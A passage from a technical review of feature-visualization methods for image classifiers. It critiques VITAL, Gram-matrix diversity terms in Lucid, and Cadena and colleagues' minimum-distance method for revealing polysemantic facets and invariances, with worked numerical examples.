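The next gradient step mainly lowers the 8. Any arrangement of 0, 1, 4 and 5 would bring the loss to zero, so the reference determines how strongly and how often the channel responds, but not where. If photographs of dogs activate an eye channel at two positions, an image covered in eyes has a high loss. Leaving position free also causes problems. Görgün and colleagues report trouble with complex scenes, such as an ambulance, and a loss of local detail that gave a Persian cat an unrealistic structure.

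With several references, the method sorts each list and averages the lists rank by rank. If the references are of different kinds, the average may describe none of them. For example, a channel for dog fur might give (0, 0, 0, 8) for a photograph of a dog and (0, 0, 0, 0) for a burrito. The average is (0, 0, 0, 4), so the method would aim for fur at half strength.

The full loss adds up these differences over channels and layers, with small penalties for noise and large pixel values. The loss depends on the unit through the choice of references. For a class output, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class. For an intermediate unit, the researchers cut the training photographs into patches and take the 50 that most strongly activate the unit, using no more than one from each photograph.

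Patches that activate an intermediate unit may share features that are irrelevant to it, such as similar backgrounds in patches that activate an ear detector, and plain matching would reproduce those features too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit, estimated with layer-wise relevance propagation, and matches the products. The relevance scores serve much the same purpose as the gradient in Goh's formula.

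### Clusters of references

For a polysemantic channel, Görgün and colleagues run k-means on 1,000 patches and make a separate image for each cluster, using 50 references from that cluster. They show results for four channels of ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, where an earlier method had produced strongly activating images of unrelated concepts. VITAL produces separate images of a burrito and a dog's body for channel 485; a mattress and a race car for channel 909; an abacus and a bell pepper for channel 1431; and a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a bulbul (a songbird) for channel 1524.

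These images are a clear improvement on the muddled hybrids produced from cluster averages in AlexNet's layer fc6. But four examples are too few to show how often the method works, and the researcher still has to choose the number of clusters. K-means also separates the references before any image is generated, so if it puts burritos in one group and dogs in another, matching each group will tend to produce one burrito and one dog. The evidence that both matter to the channel is in the patches' activations, so each image should be shown with the range of activations in its cluster.

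Görgün and colleagues did something similar with three ImageNet classes. They divided the training photographs of each class into ten clusters and made images from the 50 photographs nearest each cluster's centre. On a t-SNE map of the network's second-to-last layer, the images spread over the class instead of collapsing to one point, which the researchers take as confirmation that the images cover its different modes.

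The loss nearly guarantees this result. ResNet50's second-to-last layer averages each channel of the last block over all positions, and an average doesn't depend on order. If sort matching in the last block were perfect, the generated image would have exactly the mean code of its 50 references, however it looked to a person. Its place on the map therefore shows that the optimization succeeded, but is weak evidence that the picture displays the cluster's distinctive content.

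The same argument applies to the classification score. ResNet50 assigns 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the right class, but each class output is a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant, so an image that matched them perfectly would produce the references' mean output. In a more independent test, CLIP recognized the class in 66.6% of VITAL's images, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of images from MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and optimizes only its phase.

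### Scores for intermediate units

For 90 intermediate units of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues tested whether the generated images activate the unit as strongly as the 50 real images that activate it most. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random one of those real images. They also used the mean activation difference, which is positive if the generated images activate the unit more on average.

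| Method | AUC | Mean activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Fourier | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| MACO | 0.26 | −0.97 |

The Fourier method is activation maximization with the image stored as a sum of waves instead of pixels. VITAL's score of 0.56 is close to chance, which here means its images roughly match the strongest real images, a demanding standard.

The low scores of the other two methods are odd, since both maximize the unit's activation directly and VITAL does not. The settings may explain part of the gap. At each step, the Fourier and MACO runs optimized enlarged crops, typically about a quarter of the image's size. If the final test used the whole image, the patterns would have appeared much smaller than they did during optimization. Scoring crops of the same size would show whether VITAL's advantage remains. The scores are also for whole units, so they don't measure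 whether each of the separate images for a polysemantic channel activates it.

Görgün and colleagues also ran two user studies. In the first, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images for intermediate units matched photographs that activate those units, and described class images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three parts. The second part favours VITAL, however, because it optimizes images to resemble highly activating patches, and participants rated that resemblance.

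The second study asked 42 participants multiple-choice questions about four class outputs and nine intermediate units. It was meant to test whether visualizations help people predict how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, affect a unit. For intermediate units, participants answered 95.2% of questions correctly with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. These percentages fit 126 answers per method, which would put VITAL eight correct answers ahead of MACO. Confidence averaged 2.43 out of 3 for VITAL's intermediate units, higher than for the other methods but lower than the 2.81 for VITAL's class outputs. Görgün and colleagues list low confidence on intermediate units as a weakness. Neither study tested whether several images of one unit help more than a single image.

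### How much comes from the references

Görgün and colleagues object to methods that rely on a generative model, because a viewer can't tell which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the generator. Their own reference images raise the same problem, since they can change the picture a good deal with little effect on how the network classifies it. The supplement to *VITAL* describes a test that added images from other classes to the references. With 20 such images, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50, the network under study, still classified 99.9% of the results correctly.

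When the researchers applied the relevance scores to the class "agaric", a mushroom, the image concentrated on the cap and the colour of its spores, although people also use the stem to recognize a mushroom. Something specific to the class output had selected among the features in the reference photographs, which is evidence that VITAL does more than average them.

A stricter test would use look-alikes. For the burrito and dog channel, a researcher could collect patches of dogs that hardly activate it, make a VITAL image from them, and compare it with the original dog image. If people couldn't tell the two apart, the dog in the original would have come mostly from the references. If the original had a texture or shape that the other lacked, that feature would describe the facet better than "dog".

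### Facets taken from the network's own circuits

In one recent method, Bağcı and colleagues group a unit's activations by their causes, rather than by appearance or a researcher's list of themes. For each activation, they record a contribution vector, which lists how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. If dogs, violins and oceans activate a unit through different earlier units, their vectors point in different directions and form three clusters. The method averages the vectors in each cluster, counting those that clearly belong more heavily, and uses each average to build a separate set of weights for that concept.

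This comes closer to showing what the unit computes. Photographs of yellow and green peppers that activate a unit through the same earlier units would fall into one cluster, however different they look. The clusters still depend on which photographs are in the collection, since a concept absent from it produces no vectors.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes an earlier circuit-based method for leaving the network unchanged. Sorting a channel's activations into groups identifies the active concept, but gives feature visualization no separate unit to maximize. The paper splits the channel itself, so that ordinary activation maximization can run on each part. The resulting image shows what activates the new part, but another measurement is needed to show that the original channel responds to it.

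*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) produces descriptions in words. It takes the images that activate a unit most, crops each to the region responsible, clusters the crops, and labels each cluster by comparing it with a preset list of concepts. Cropping removes much of the background that could otherwise determine the clusters, but the preset list has the same difficulty as Goh's probes, because a facet that isn't on the list gets the nearest available name.

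Generative models are another source of varied images. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt so that a diffusion model generates images from it that activate a chosen unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that using a prompt loses information, which matters little for class outputs because their labels are already words, but matters more for internal units.

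## Penalizing similar feature correlations within a batch

The methods described so far need something besides the network under study, such as photographs, a list of themes or a generative model. The alternative is to optimize a batch of images together and add to the objective a diversity term that increases as the images differ more. Alexander Mordvintsev introduced such a term and Chris Olah refined it. They published it with Ludwig Schubert in *Feature Visualization*, where they measured the difference between images with Gram matrices, a tool from texture synthesis.

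### Gram matrices in texture synthesis and style transfer

A convolutional layer computes one response per channel at every position. If Fᵢₖ is the response of channel i at position k, the layer's Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of channels:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ.

The entry is large if channels i and j respond strongly at the same positions. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) therefore describes it as a measure of how often two features appear together. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix doesn't record where they appear.

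Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced this use of the matrix in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. A texture such as gravel looks similar everywhere, so they wanted a description that ignores position. They computed the Gram matrices of a texture photograph in several layers of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. Then they started from random noise and changed the pixels until the new image had nearly the same matrices. With enough layers, the results were almost indistinguishable from the original texture. When they used the matrices of an ordinary scene photograph instead, the method reproduced small pieces of the scene but lost their overall arrangement.

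The same researchers applied the idea to paintings in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015). Their style transfer method keeps an image's responses in one layer close to those of a photograph, while matching its Gram matrices in several layers to those of a painting. The diversity term reverses the second part. The developers of Lucent, a software library for feature visualization, describe the term in their documentation as penalizing similarity of style instead of encouraging it.

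Gram matrices are texture statistics, but in late layers they hold a lot of information about the kinds of object in an image. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Images of cats and cars should therefore have clearly different Gram matrices in such a layer, even though the matrices don't record the layout of either image.

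### The diversity term and the joint objective

To compare images a and b, write the entries of each Gram matrix as one long list, vec(G), and take the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cₐᵦ = vec(Gₐ)·vec(Gᵦ) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(Gᵦ)‖).

The diversity term is the negative sum of these similarities over all pairs of different images. If a(xᵢ) is the unit's activation on image i, the joint objective to maximize is

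Σᵢ a(xᵢ) − λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cᵢⱼ.

The double sum counts each pair twice. The weight λ controls the trade-off between high activation and making the images less alike.

The cosine has an advantage over the squared difference between Gram matrices that style transfer uses, because it ignores the overall scale of the responses. Doubling every response in an image multiplies its Gram matrix by four but leaves the cosine unchanged, so two images don't count as different just because one has more contrast. However, the cosine is limited to values between 0 and 1 in a ReLU layer, where no response is negative.

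For a batch of four images, one optimization step works as follows:

1. Shift, scale and rotate each image by small random amounts, which discourages high-frequency noise.
2. Run the images through the network. For each one, record the unit's activation and the Gram matrix of a chosen layer.
3. Scale each Gram matrix to length 1 and take the dot product of every pair. Four images form six pairs.
4. Add up the four activations and subtract 2λ times the sum of the six dot products.
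5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to all four images, and update them together.

The images influence one another through the gradient of the cosine. With respect to the responses Fₐ of image a, it is

∂cₐᵦ/∂Fₐ = (2/‖Gₐ‖)(Ĝᵦ − cₐᵦĜₐ)Fₐ,

where Ĝ is a Gram matrix scaled to length 1. The optimization moves against this gradient, so it weakens combinations of channels that are relatively more prominent in image b than in image a. If the scaled matrices are equal, cₐᵦ is 1 and the bracket is zero. Two identical images therefore never separate, and each image in the batch needs its own random start. Even then the pressure is probably weak at first, because images of random noise all have much the same texture.

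The term can separate the two patterns of the sum unit, u·x + v·x, which random restarts always blend. Suppose one channel measures u·x, another measures v·x, and the layer has only one position. For two images of length 1, the best solution at any weight below about 0.18 is two copies of the blend. At a weight of 0.5, the best pair is one image that is nearly all u (0.98u + 0.21v) and one that is nearly all v (0.21u + 0.98v). Each produces 84% of the unit's maximum response. The weight therefore determines whether a researcher sees one kind of image or two for the same unit.

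### Why the term ignores rearrangement

A layer with two channels and four positions is enough to show which differences count. Suppose that channel 1 detects stripes and channel 2 detects dots, and that three images produce these responses:

| Image | Channel 1 (stripes) | Channel 2 (dots) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| C | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |

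Image A has stripes on the left and dots on the right. Image B is A with the halves swapped. Image C has stripes and dots together on the left and nothing on the right.

In A, each channel's dot product with itself is 2, and the dot product of the two channels is 0 because they never respond at the same position. Written as a list, the Gram matrix is (2, 0, 0, 2). Image B has the same matrix, so the cosine of A and B is 1. The matrix for C is (2, 2, 2, 2). Its dot product with A's matrix is 8, and the lengths of the matrices for A and C are √8 and 4, so their cosine is 8/(4√8), or about 0.71.

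Comparing the responses position by position reverses the ranking. All eight responses differ by 1 between A and B, so the Euclidean distance is √8, or about 2.83. Only four differ between A and C, so the distance is 2. By this measure, A is closer to C than to B, even though A and B have identical Gram matrices.

The reason becomes clear when the dot product of two Gram matrices is written out by position:

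vec(Gₐ)·vec(Gᵦ) = Σₖ Σₗ (fₖ·gₗ)².

Here fₖ lists the responses of all channels at position k in image a, and gₗ lists those at position l in image b. The formula compares every position in one image with every position in the other, so the arrangement of features within each image doesn't affect the result. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) uses the same squared dot product to prove that matching Gram matrices amounts to matching two distributions of local responses. The diversity term pushes these distributions apart, so it rewards an image for containing new features or new combinations of features, but not for putting the same features elsewhere.

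This makes the term poorly suited to finding shift invariance. A complex cell responds to a striped patch regardless of where the stripes fall, but patches that differ only in stripe position have almost the same texture. Including several of them in the batch would therefore improve the objective very little.

Two other common choices make the problem worse. The first is to maximize a whole channel averaged over positions. The channel's activation hardly depends on position either, and as Cadena and colleagues point out, this method can't detect the phase invariance of a single neuron. The second is to use the random shifts in step 1, which blur any small difference in position between images. A search for shift invariance should maximize a neuron at one position and use a distance that takes position into account.

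The Gram matrix captures some information about layout. Each response depends on the arrangement of pixels within its receptive field, so the matrix is unaffected only by rearrangements of pieces about that size or larger. It also captures some information about position near the image's edges. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a small yellow box in the bottom left corner of a source picture reappeared near that corner in their synthesized textures. They traced this to channels that respond only along the image border, possibly because the network pads its inputs with zeros.

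### The implementation in Lucid

Lucid is the open-source library that Olah and colleagues released with their article. Its example notebook visualizes channel 9 of mixed5a, a late layer of GoogLeNet, with a batch of four 128 × 128-pixel images. The objective is the channel's activation before the ReLU minus 100 times the diversity function, which Lucid computes from the whole mixed5a layer. The article adds a negative diversity term to the objective, but Lucid's function returns the similarity itself, so the notebook subtracts it.

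The sign is easy to get wrong. Code in a PyTorch forum post, *How to penalize cosine similarity using torch.nn.CosineSimilarity?*, does the same calculation but stores the negative sum in a variable named "loss". Programs normally minimize a loss, and minimizing this one by itself would make the images more alike.

The forum code also divides the sum by the number of images, n. In Lucent, which is a PyTorch version of Lucid, the activation of a channel is likewise an average over the batch. With both of these choices, the objective becomes

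(1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ) − λ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cᵢⱼ].

Each image is now penalized for its similarity to each of the n − 1 others. With a weight of 100, the penalty per image would be 300 for four identical images but 700 for eight. A weight that works well for four images may therefore be too strong for a larger batch.

After 512 steps, the objective in the Lucid notebook was 745. If Lucid scales the sum in the same way, the penalty was at most 300 and the average activation was between 745 and 1,045, so the penalty was at most 29% of the activation. The notebook doesn't print the two parts separately or report the activation for a run without the diversity term, so we can't tell how much the term reduced the activation.

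The same penalty weight can have different effects in different runs because the penalty has a fixed range and the activation doesn't. In a Lucid tutorial, channel 476 of mixed4a reached 2,420 when the program optimized the image without random transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to two pixels, and 1,151 with the default transformations. Relative to the activation, a weight of 100 would be about twice as strong with the default transformations as with none. Researchers who want comparable sets of images could instead choose the weight for each unit so that its images keep a fixed share of the activation it reaches without the penalty.

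The choice of layer determines which differences the diversity term rewards. Gatys and colleagues found that the Gram matrices of the first layer alone capture little more than the strength of each spatial frequency, whereas those of later layers capture larger and more complex structures. A diversity term applied to an early layer should therefore mainly vary colours and fine patterns, and one applied to a late layer should vary parts and types of object.

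The notebook measures diversity in the unit's own layer, so the Gram matrix includes the unit's channel, which the optimization makes respond strongly in every image. Suppose that channel responds at 3 everywhere in two images, and each image also activates a different second channel at 1. The images share only the feature under study, but the cosine between their Gram matrices is (9/10)², or 0.81. If the second channels also respond at 3, the cosine drops to (9/18)², or 0.25. The diversity term therefore favours images that strongly activate additional channels, whether or not those channels are related to the unit. Leaving the unit's own channel out of the Gram matrix would reduce this pressure.

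### Four units in GoogLeNet

Olah and colleagues illustrated the term with four GoogLeNet channels in 2017. They generated four images per channel and showed them beside an ordinary optimized image and dataset examples.

Unit 97 of mixed4a responds to curves. Its diverse images show four distinct curved patterns, which the researchers described as different facets of the unit. They displayed dataset examples next to the images but didn't discuss which photographs matched which pattern.

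**Unit 143 of mixed4a**, the fur-texture unit, looks at first like a detector of dogs' heads. It is the only one of the four units for which they explained their reasoning. They formed the fur hypothesis from the diverse images, then checked it against the dataset examples and found it "broadly correct". The most useful of these examples is a photograph of a spoon, because a detector of fur-like texture and colour might respond to it but a detector of dogs' heads should not.

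Unit 9 of mixed5a responds to balls. The diverse images show several types of ball that look quite different, and the balls in the dataset examples also vary. The notebook in Lucid reproduces this result.

Visualizations of unit 55 in mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. The dataset examples also contained animal faces and car bodies, which suggests that the cars were not an artifact. Olah and colleagues took such mixtures as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

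These comparisons are informative because the optimization did not use the photographs. When cars appear both in an optimized image and among the photographs that activate the unit most, two separate searches have produced the same result. Such agreement would be less informative with VITAL or cluster averages, because those methods build their images from photographs.

The evidence is still only visual. The article doesn't report the unit's activation on each diverse image, so a reader can't tell whether the car image activated unit 55 as strongly as the cat image. The researchers chose the four units as illustrations and don't say how often the term revealed something new in other units. A stricter test would be to write down a prediction from the diverse images, have someone else collect photographs that do and don't fit it, and compare the unit's responses to the two groups.

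The article's appendix, which visualizes every channel in GoogLeNet's nine main modules, from 3a to 5b, suggests where the method is most useful. *Feature Visualization* reports that in module 4d some neurons begin to respond to several unrelated concepts, and it recommends checking both the diverse images and the dataset examples. One unit in 4e responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments, such as guitars. Most visualizations in 5b are "nonsensical collages", and identifying a subject in them usually takes both kinds of evidence.

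### Unrelated objects and unnatural divisions

One of the two objections Olah and colleagues raised to their own method is that it can add unrelated objects, such as eyes. The Gram matrix helps explain why the diversity term does this. Suppose the unit's preferred texture fills ten positions and activates its channel at 1 in each. In a second image, an eye replaces the texture at one position and activates a different channel at 3. The unit loses 10% of its activation. The first Gram matrix has a single nonzero entry, 10, for the texture. The second has 9 for the texture and 3², also 9, for the eye, so the cosine similarity between the two matrices falls from 1 to 0.71.

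One small eye changed the cosine as much as the difference between images A and C above. The Gram matrix squares the responses, so a small object that activates its channel strongly can count as much as a texture that fills the rest of the image. Any channel that is easy to activate strongly could have this effect. Eyes may be especially common in GoogLeNet's images because many ImageNet classes are animals. The *Feature Visualization* appendix includes a unit in module 4a that responds to dogs' eyes.

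A diverse set of images is better evidence about which features a unit doesn't need than about which it responds to, because some objects may be there only to make the images different. If an image without eyes activates unit 143 strongly, the unit doesn't need eyes to activate. But if eyes appear in one of several diverse images, the unit may not be responding to them. To check whether an object is an artifact, a researcher can cover it with the surrounding texture and measure the activation again. If the activation stays the same or rises, the object was probably an artifact.

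Their other objection is that the images may divide a unit's facets in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, the objective doesn't favour a separate image for each type of ball. Four images that each combine a soccer ball's panels with a golf ball's dimples, in different proportions and colours, could also have a low total similarity. A low score therefore doesn't show that the images correspond to distinct kinds of object. Because the score adds up the similarity of every pair of images, it can also be low when the images leave gaps in the range that the unit responds to.

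The number of images in a batch doesn't show how many facets a unit has, because the researcher chooses that number in advance, as with the number of clusters in multifaceted feature visualization. A batch of four images will differ from each other whether the unit has two facets, ten facets or one continuous range.

### Other measures of difference

The diversity term can take other forms. Olah and colleagues mention penalizing the cosine similarity of the images themselves, or using ideas from style transfer, but say they don't yet have "much understanding of their benefits". In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as maximizing an image's distance from a reference image, measured, for example, by cosine similarity between pixels. This is closer to the cosine penalty than to the Gram matrix term that produced the published images. Nguyen and colleagues also ask how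 far apart two images should be, and by which measure.

The choice matters even for the three small images above. The last column applies cosine similarity to the layer's responses, without computing Gram matrices:

| Pair | Cosine of Gram matrices | Euclidean distance of responses | Cosine of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| A and C | 0.71 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Both measures that keep track of position score the swapped image B as the more different one. They could therefore help find shift invariance, but they would also fill a batch with shifted copies of one texture when the researcher wants different textures. Measuring the cosine between pixels has another weakness, since shifting fine stripes by half their spacing can produce an image that scores as completely different but looks nearly identical to a person.

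Measures can ignore position without using Gram matrices. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* replaces these matrices with other ways of aligning the distributions of local responses, and concludes that style transfer doesn't require products of pairs of channels. These alternatives could also serve as diversity terms, and one that doesn't square the responses might be less prone to adding small, intense objects such as eyes.

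Cadena and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, using the Euclidean distance between responses in the layer before the unit as their measure. The two groups worked with different networks, units and image regularizers, so their published images don't show which measure is better. A fair comparison would apply each measure to the same units, adjust the weights until the images keep the same share of the maximum activation, and test how well each set predicts the unit's responses to new photographs.

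## Maximizing the smallest distance between images

The Gram matrix term barely rewards shifting a stripe, which is the kind of variation Cadena and colleagues wanted to find. They compared images by a distance that takes position into account, and rewarded only the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. They aimed to cover the whole range of images to which a unit responds, such as stripes at every phase for a complex cell.

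### The objective and the choice of weight

For a batch of images x₁ to xₙ, the method maximizes

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ minᵢ≠ⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term is the unit's total activation. The second term uses P(x), the probability that the generative image model PixelCNN++ assigns to x, so it favours natural-looking images. PixelCNN++ computes this probability by predicting each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplying the probabilities. The third term uses d, the Euclidean distance between two images' responses in the convolutional layer just before the unit's own, compared position by position.

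For one unit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with white-noise images the size of the unit's receptive field. The published sets contain six images.
2. Run them through the network and record the unit's activation and the preceding layer's responses.
3. Compute the distance for every pair (15 pairs for six images) and find the smallest.
4. Move all the images along the gradient of the objective. Hold each image's length at half the average for ImageNet patches of that size, and weaken the high frequencies in the gradient.
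5. Continue until the objective converges, for at most 1,000 steps.
6. Repeat with λ = 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 20.48. Keep the largest λ that leaves the average activation above a set share of the maximum.

In step 4, the third term pushes apart only the closest pair of images. Once another pair becomes the closest, the term pushes that pair apart instead.

The required share was 80% for a model of a complex cell and 90% for units in image networks. Cadena and colleagues chose 80% because the model cell's response stays above that level at every phase, which a researcher wouldn't know about an unfamiliar unit. They chose 90% by looking at the images.

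The rule has two weaknesses. Because λ doubles at each step, one unit may end up at 97% of its maximum activation and another at 90.5%, so the second loses more activation in exchange for variety. Interpolating each unit's distance at exactly 90% would make the comparison fairer. The rule also constrains only the average activation. Five images at 98% and one at 50% average 90%, so the set can include an image that the unit responds to weakly.

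### Smallest distance or average distance

Cadena and colleagues justify using the minimum distance with the energy model of a complex cell, which responds equally to every phase. They argue that the average distance is largest when half the images have one phase and half have the opposite phase, so the set contains only two distinct images. They write that evenly spaced phases give a smaller average when there are more than four images.

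The patches cos φ u + sin φ v lie on a circle of radius 1, so two patches whose phases differ by θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. Six evenly spaced images have six pairs at a distance of 1, six at 1.73 and three at 2, for a total of 22.4. Two clumps of three at opposite points on the circle have nine pairs at a distance of 2 and six at 0, for a total of 18. The average distance is therefore larger for the even spread.

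The same holds for any number of images. If each image is paired with its k-th neighbour around the circle, the n gaps add up to k full turns. Because sin(θ/2) is concave over a full turn, the sum of the distances is largest when all the gaps are equal.

Squared distances produce a tie. For vectors of length 1,

Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = n² − ‖Σᵢ xᵢ‖²,

so every arrangement whose vectors cancel out scores n². For six images, both the even spread and the two clumps score 36.

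The two arrangements also tie when measured by angle, with a total of 1,620 degrees each. Tan (2016) proves in *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere* that the average angle is largest for exactly those distributions that are centrally symmetric, meaning that they put equal weight on opposite points. If the angles are first raised to a power above 1, two opposite clumps become the only optimum. Cadena and colleagues refer to Euclidean distance, but the average they give for the clumps, 90 degrees, is an angle. Evenly spaced images have the same average angle.

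Their example therefore doesn't support using the minimum distance instead of the average, but other cases do. Many invariances, such as tolerance for line thickness, are ranges with two ends rather than closed circles. *Comparative Analysis of Indicators for Multiobjective Diversity Optimization* (Pereverdieva, Ezendam and colleagues, 2024) shows that on a straight line, two tight pairs at the ends have a larger sum of distances than four evenly spaced points.

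The layers of a ReLU network have a similar limit, since two lists of non-negative responses are at most 90 degrees apart. A quarter circle is the simplest picture of this:

| Arrangement | Smallest distance | Sum of distances | Sum of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full circle, six images evenly spaced | 1.00 | 22.4 | −3.0 |
| Full circle, three images at each of two opposite points | 0 | 18.0 | −3.0 |
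| Quarter circle, images at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | 0.52 | 4.97 | 3.6 |
| Quarter circle, two images at 0° and two at 90° | 0 | 5.66 | 2.0 |

On the quarter circle, the sum of distances favours duplicates, and so does a penalty on the sum of cosines, the form used for Lucid's diversity term. That penalty is equivalent to rewarding squared distances, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. Duplicates become a problem when the batch has more images than there are kinds of variation that still activate the unit. If four images can each activate different features in the layer, all their cosines can be zero and no duplicates are needed.

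Pereverdieva and colleagues point out that the minimum distance depends only on the closest pair. If four images form two close pairs, moving the two pairs further apart doesn't change the score. One alternative they analyse is the Riesz energy, Σ 1/dˢ, which the optimization would minimize. A near-duplicate makes this sum very large, but every other pair still contributes to it.

The smallest distance also depends on batch size. For the same cell, six evenly spaced phases are 1.00 apart and twelve are 0.52 apart. Measurements of a unit's invariance are therefore comparable only between batches of equal size.

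### Recovering phases and testing VGG-19

Cadena and colleagues first tried the method on their simulated Hubel and Wiesel cell, for which most restarts had returned the same patch. With λ = 2, the phases of the six images were evenly spaced over the full range. With λ = 10, the distance term dominated and some of the images no longer suited the cell. The curve of smallest distance against activation was clearly different for a simple cell, which suggested using the distance as a measure of invariance.

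They then turned to VGG-19. In their earlier work, the layers around conv3_1 had best predicted activity in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, including the activity of many complex cells, so they expected to find invariances in those layers.

In conv3_1, which has 256 channels, the distance term increased the smallest distance by a factor of 2 to 100 compared with six runs at λ = 0. The average activation fell by no more than 10%. The published histogram of the distance ratios ends at 25, so the factor of 100 is either an outlier beyond the plotted range or a mistake.

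The final distance is a better guide than the ratio to how far the images can differ. The ratio shows how much the restarts missed, but a large ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large invariance. If two of the six runs at λ = 0 happen to end at nearly the same image, the smallest distance starts close to zero, and even a modest final distance is a huge multiple of it.

Cadena and colleagues repeated the test on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Its units gained much less diversity for the same loss of activation, and the researchers concluded that training had produced the invariances. This rules out the possibility that any network with this architecture would give the same result. However, they scaled the distances in both networks to equal 1 at λ = 0, so the comparison is again between gains. If restarts in the random network already gave more varied images, its diversity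 would have had less room to increase.

Some of the variety comes from the threshold, as a linear filter u·x shows. If images have length 1, the filter's response is 0.9 for any image 0.9u + 0.44w, where w is a pattern of length 1 orthogonal to u. With suitable choices of w, six such images can all be 0.68 apart. At a threshold of 80%, they can be 0.93 apart, almost as far as the six evenly spaced phases of a perfect complex cell. Yet the filter has no invariance of the kind the researchers were looking for, since any pattern w replaces some of u and lowers the response.

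This calculation uses distances between pixels. Measuring distance in the preceding layer instead limits the effect, because a pattern that the layer doesn't detect adds nothing to the distance. The natural-image term excludes many other patterns. Running the whole procedure on a linear unit with the same inputs would show how much variety remains.

### Texture detectors and shape detectors

The images from VGG-19 suggested two kinds of invariance. One unit in conv3_1 responds to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour. The grid can shift or rotate without reducing the response, but the spacing and colour of its lines matter. Cadena and colleagues call such units texture detectors. Another unit in the same layer responds to a circular pattern in the lower half of its receptive field. The pattern has to be there, but its size and colours can vary. They call such units shape detectors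 and describe them as tolerant of local deformations.

They measured the two properties with two indices, both based on the unit's six diverse images.

**The shift-invariance index** measures whether a unit responds to its preferred texture at any offset. The researchers optimize one image, twice the size of the receptive field, to maximize the unit's average activation across all crops from it. A soft circular window fades out the edges of each crop. The index is the average activation on the crops divided by the average on the six diverse images. It is high for a grid detector, because any crop contains a suitable grid, and lower for the circle detector, because most crops would have the circle in the wrong place.

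**The linear-combination index** measures how strongly blends of the diverse images still activate the unit. The researchers average each of the 15 pairs pixel by pixel and rescale the result to the original length. They then divide the average activation on these blends by the average on the six images. Blending two grids with different orientations disrupts both patterns, so texture detectors tend to score low.

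A toy unit shows why a shape detector can score high. The unit detects a corner by combining two complex cells, one for a horizontal edge and one for a vertical edge. Each edge can move a little without lowering the response. The average of two patches that differ only in phase has an intermediate phase, so a blend of two acceptable corners is another acceptable corner.

Across the layers of VGG-19, units that scored high on one index tended to score low on the other, most clearly in the conv3 block. Higher layers within a block were also less shift-invariant. The definitions don't force this pattern, since Cadena and colleagues note that a complex cell would score high on both. But if the cell's images have six perfectly spaced phases, three of the 15 pairs are exact opposites and cancel to a blank image, which would lower its score on the linear-combination index.

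The index can also be high for units with little invariance. In the linear-filter example, the average of two images that each activate the filter at 0.9 contains less of the irrelevant patterns than either image. After rescaling, it activates the filter at about 0.96, which gives an index of 1.06. The index is even higher for the sum unit u·x + v·x on the pair u and v, because their blend is the image that activates the unit most. A high linear-combination index is therefore evidence of tolerance to deformation only if the blended images are far apart and are visible deformations of one pattern.

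Maximizing a whole channel hides phase invariance and can also hide the shape a unit responds to. One unit in conv3_1 responds to a circle at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left. The image optimized for all positions at once looked like a field of oriented edges, without this arrangement.

### ResNet-50 and a model of the visual cortex

Cadena and colleagues also studied the early layers of ResNet-50, up to its fourth block, where the receptive fields are similar in size to those in VGG-19. ResNet-50 was trained on the same photographs and classifies them about as well, but it has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. At the 90% threshold, the images for its units were less diverse on average than those for VGG-19's units. Crops from the large texture resembled the diverse images for almost no units, so the shift-invariance indices were much lower. Blends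 of the diverse images still activated the units strongly.

The researchers took this as a sign that ResNet-50 units tolerate local changes but not shifts in phase. Nearly linear filters would also produce similar images, low shift invariance and high activation on blends. Reporting each unit's smallest distance beside its two indices would help tell these explanations apart.

The difference between the two networks is still useful to know, since ordinary activation maximization would not have revealed it. Cadena and colleagues suggest that the difference could explain why VGG's features work better than those of residual networks for texture synthesis and style transfer. The two networks differ in more than their skip connections, so testing this explanation would require changing one design choice at a time.

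Finally, they applied the method to a three-layer network trained to predict how neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys respond to photographs. The diverse images differed in phase for some model neurons, as expected for complex cells, and kept the same phase for others, as expected for simple cells. The researchers saw no further invariances and concluded that the cells probably have no other major ones. That conclusion depends on the model, because a three-layer network may fail to learn an invariance that the neurons have, and photographs may not vary enough in the relevant way to teach it. Later experiments in mice, described in the next section, tested synthesized images on real neurons.

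### Other activation levels and other distances

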